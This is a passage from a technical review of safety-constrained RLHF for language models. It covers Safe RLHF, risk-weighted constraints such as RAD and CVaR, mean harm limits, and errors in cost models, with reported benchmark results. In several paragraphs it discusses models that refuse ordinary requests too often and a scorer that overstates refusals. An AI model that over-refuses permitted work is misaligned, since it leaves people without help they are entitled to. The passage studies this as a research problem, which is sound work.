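Another approach compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Suppose 100 responses from each model are sorted by cost and compared rank by rank. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs are *stochastically smaller*, so many safe answers can't make up for a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called RAD on this idea. The designer can weight the ranks equally or give more weight to the highest-cost responses, for example with the weights that define CVaR.

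The training constraint is looser than the idea behind it. It requires the weighted improvements to total at least κ, and ignores ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose that κ is 10 and every reference response has a cost of 0. If 90 of the new model's 100 responses have a cost of −12 and the other ten have a cost of +30, its average improvement with equal weights is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so it passes. Its mean cost is −7.8, so it would fail a mean limit of −10. With equal weights, the constraint is never stricter than the corresponding mean limit. If the weights cover only the worst tenth of responses, this model has no improvement at those ranks and fails.

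Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10, using three random seeds. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The "power" and "exponential" weights in the table rise smoothly towards the highest-cost responses.

| Method | Safe, by cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
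|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38 / 22 / 40 | similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25 | lower |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30 / 49 / 21 | similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28 / 52 / 20 | similar |

The equal-weight version serves as a control because it uses the same method without emphasising the tail. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, so the gain of three or four points in the other versions probably comes from their weights, though the equal-weight version's safe share varied by five points between seeds. The same cost model was used for training and for measuring these shares. On HarmBench, power weights had a clear lead, while CVaR weights led by less than the variation between seeds.

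The model trained with CVaR weights had a lower CVaR than the Safe RLHF model but a higher average cost, so each model was safer by the measure it was trained on.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the lowest rewards to improve the worst responses, but it sets no separate limit on harm.

### The case for the mean limit

Mean harm is easier to estimate than the tail, even from a single training batch. If 5 per cent of responses are harmful, an estimate of that share from a batch of 128 responses has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

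A language model that samples from its full distribution also cannot strictly meet a harm limit on every response, because it gives every possible text some probability, including harmful text. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise several parts of Safe RLHF but keep the limit on average harm, because they expect a limit on each response to make training brittle.

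A harm limit can also reduce excessive caution, because once the model meets the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues saw this in their third round, when the model was safe enough and training mostly maintained its harmlessness. But a harm limit doesn't penalise refusals directly, so a model that refuses too often can satisfy it. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) considers a second limit, on the expected share of refusals, for training models that process images and text. Limiting the average suits refusals because one unnecessary refusal usually does little damage, so what matters is how often they happen.

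### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to a score, and the score can be wrong. On test data from all three rounds, Safe RLHF's combined cost model classified 86 per cent of responses correctly. Suppose that it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and that 5 per cent of responses are harmful. It then flags 0.05 × 0.86 + 0.95 × 0.14 = 17.6 per cent of responses, about three quarters of them wrongly, and misses harmful responses amounting to 0.7 per cent of the total. A mean limit, a tail limit and a limit on each response would all fail to catch these. RePO stops reducing the cost of a response once the model scores it below zero, even if the response is harmful. It also treats false alarms more harshly than a mean limit does, because low scores on other responses can't offset them.

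A cost model can rank responses correctly and still distort an expected cost limit if its scores are too high on average. In *Safety as a Budget*, a scorer overstated refusals by 0.16. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which of two responses scores better, so the language model can still learn from the comparison. But the multiplier depends on the average score. A separate judge found only 2 per cent unnecessary refusals, which the scorer's error would raise to 18 per cent, and the refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3. The share of harmful answers on new prompts was 7.6 per cent, only slightly below the 8.9 per cent without limits. Pushing the model to refuse less may have cancelled much of the effect of the harm limit.

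Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. The model labelled as unsafe a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because of words about picking locks. It marked only 94 of 1,000 responses by a Safe RLHF model as safe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained on 2,500 responses labelled only as safe or unsafe, marked 786 of the same 1,000 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those.

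These figures are hard to reconcile with the RePO study, where Safe RLHF's cost model rated about 91 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, not 9 per cent. The prompts differed, but a gap this large may also come from different versions of the cost model or from how each team interpreted its scores.

Pandit and colleagues also propose a mathematical cause. Five responses to one prompt produce ten pairwise rankings but only five safety labels, so the rankings could push a harmless response's score above zero merely because other responses are safer. This comparison is valid only if each label enters the loss once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair includes the labels of both responses, so the ten rankings come with 20 label terms. If all five responses are harmless and training can set their scores freely, the label terms keep every score below zero. Keyword errors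 need another explanation, such as too few examples of harmless answers on alarming subjects.

Replacing the cost model appeared to make responses safer. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 98 of Safe RLHF's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 from the model that Pandit and colleagues had trained with it. The difference was smaller when human judges compared the two models for harmlessness on 1,172 prompts. They preferred Pandit and colleagues' model 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new cost model.
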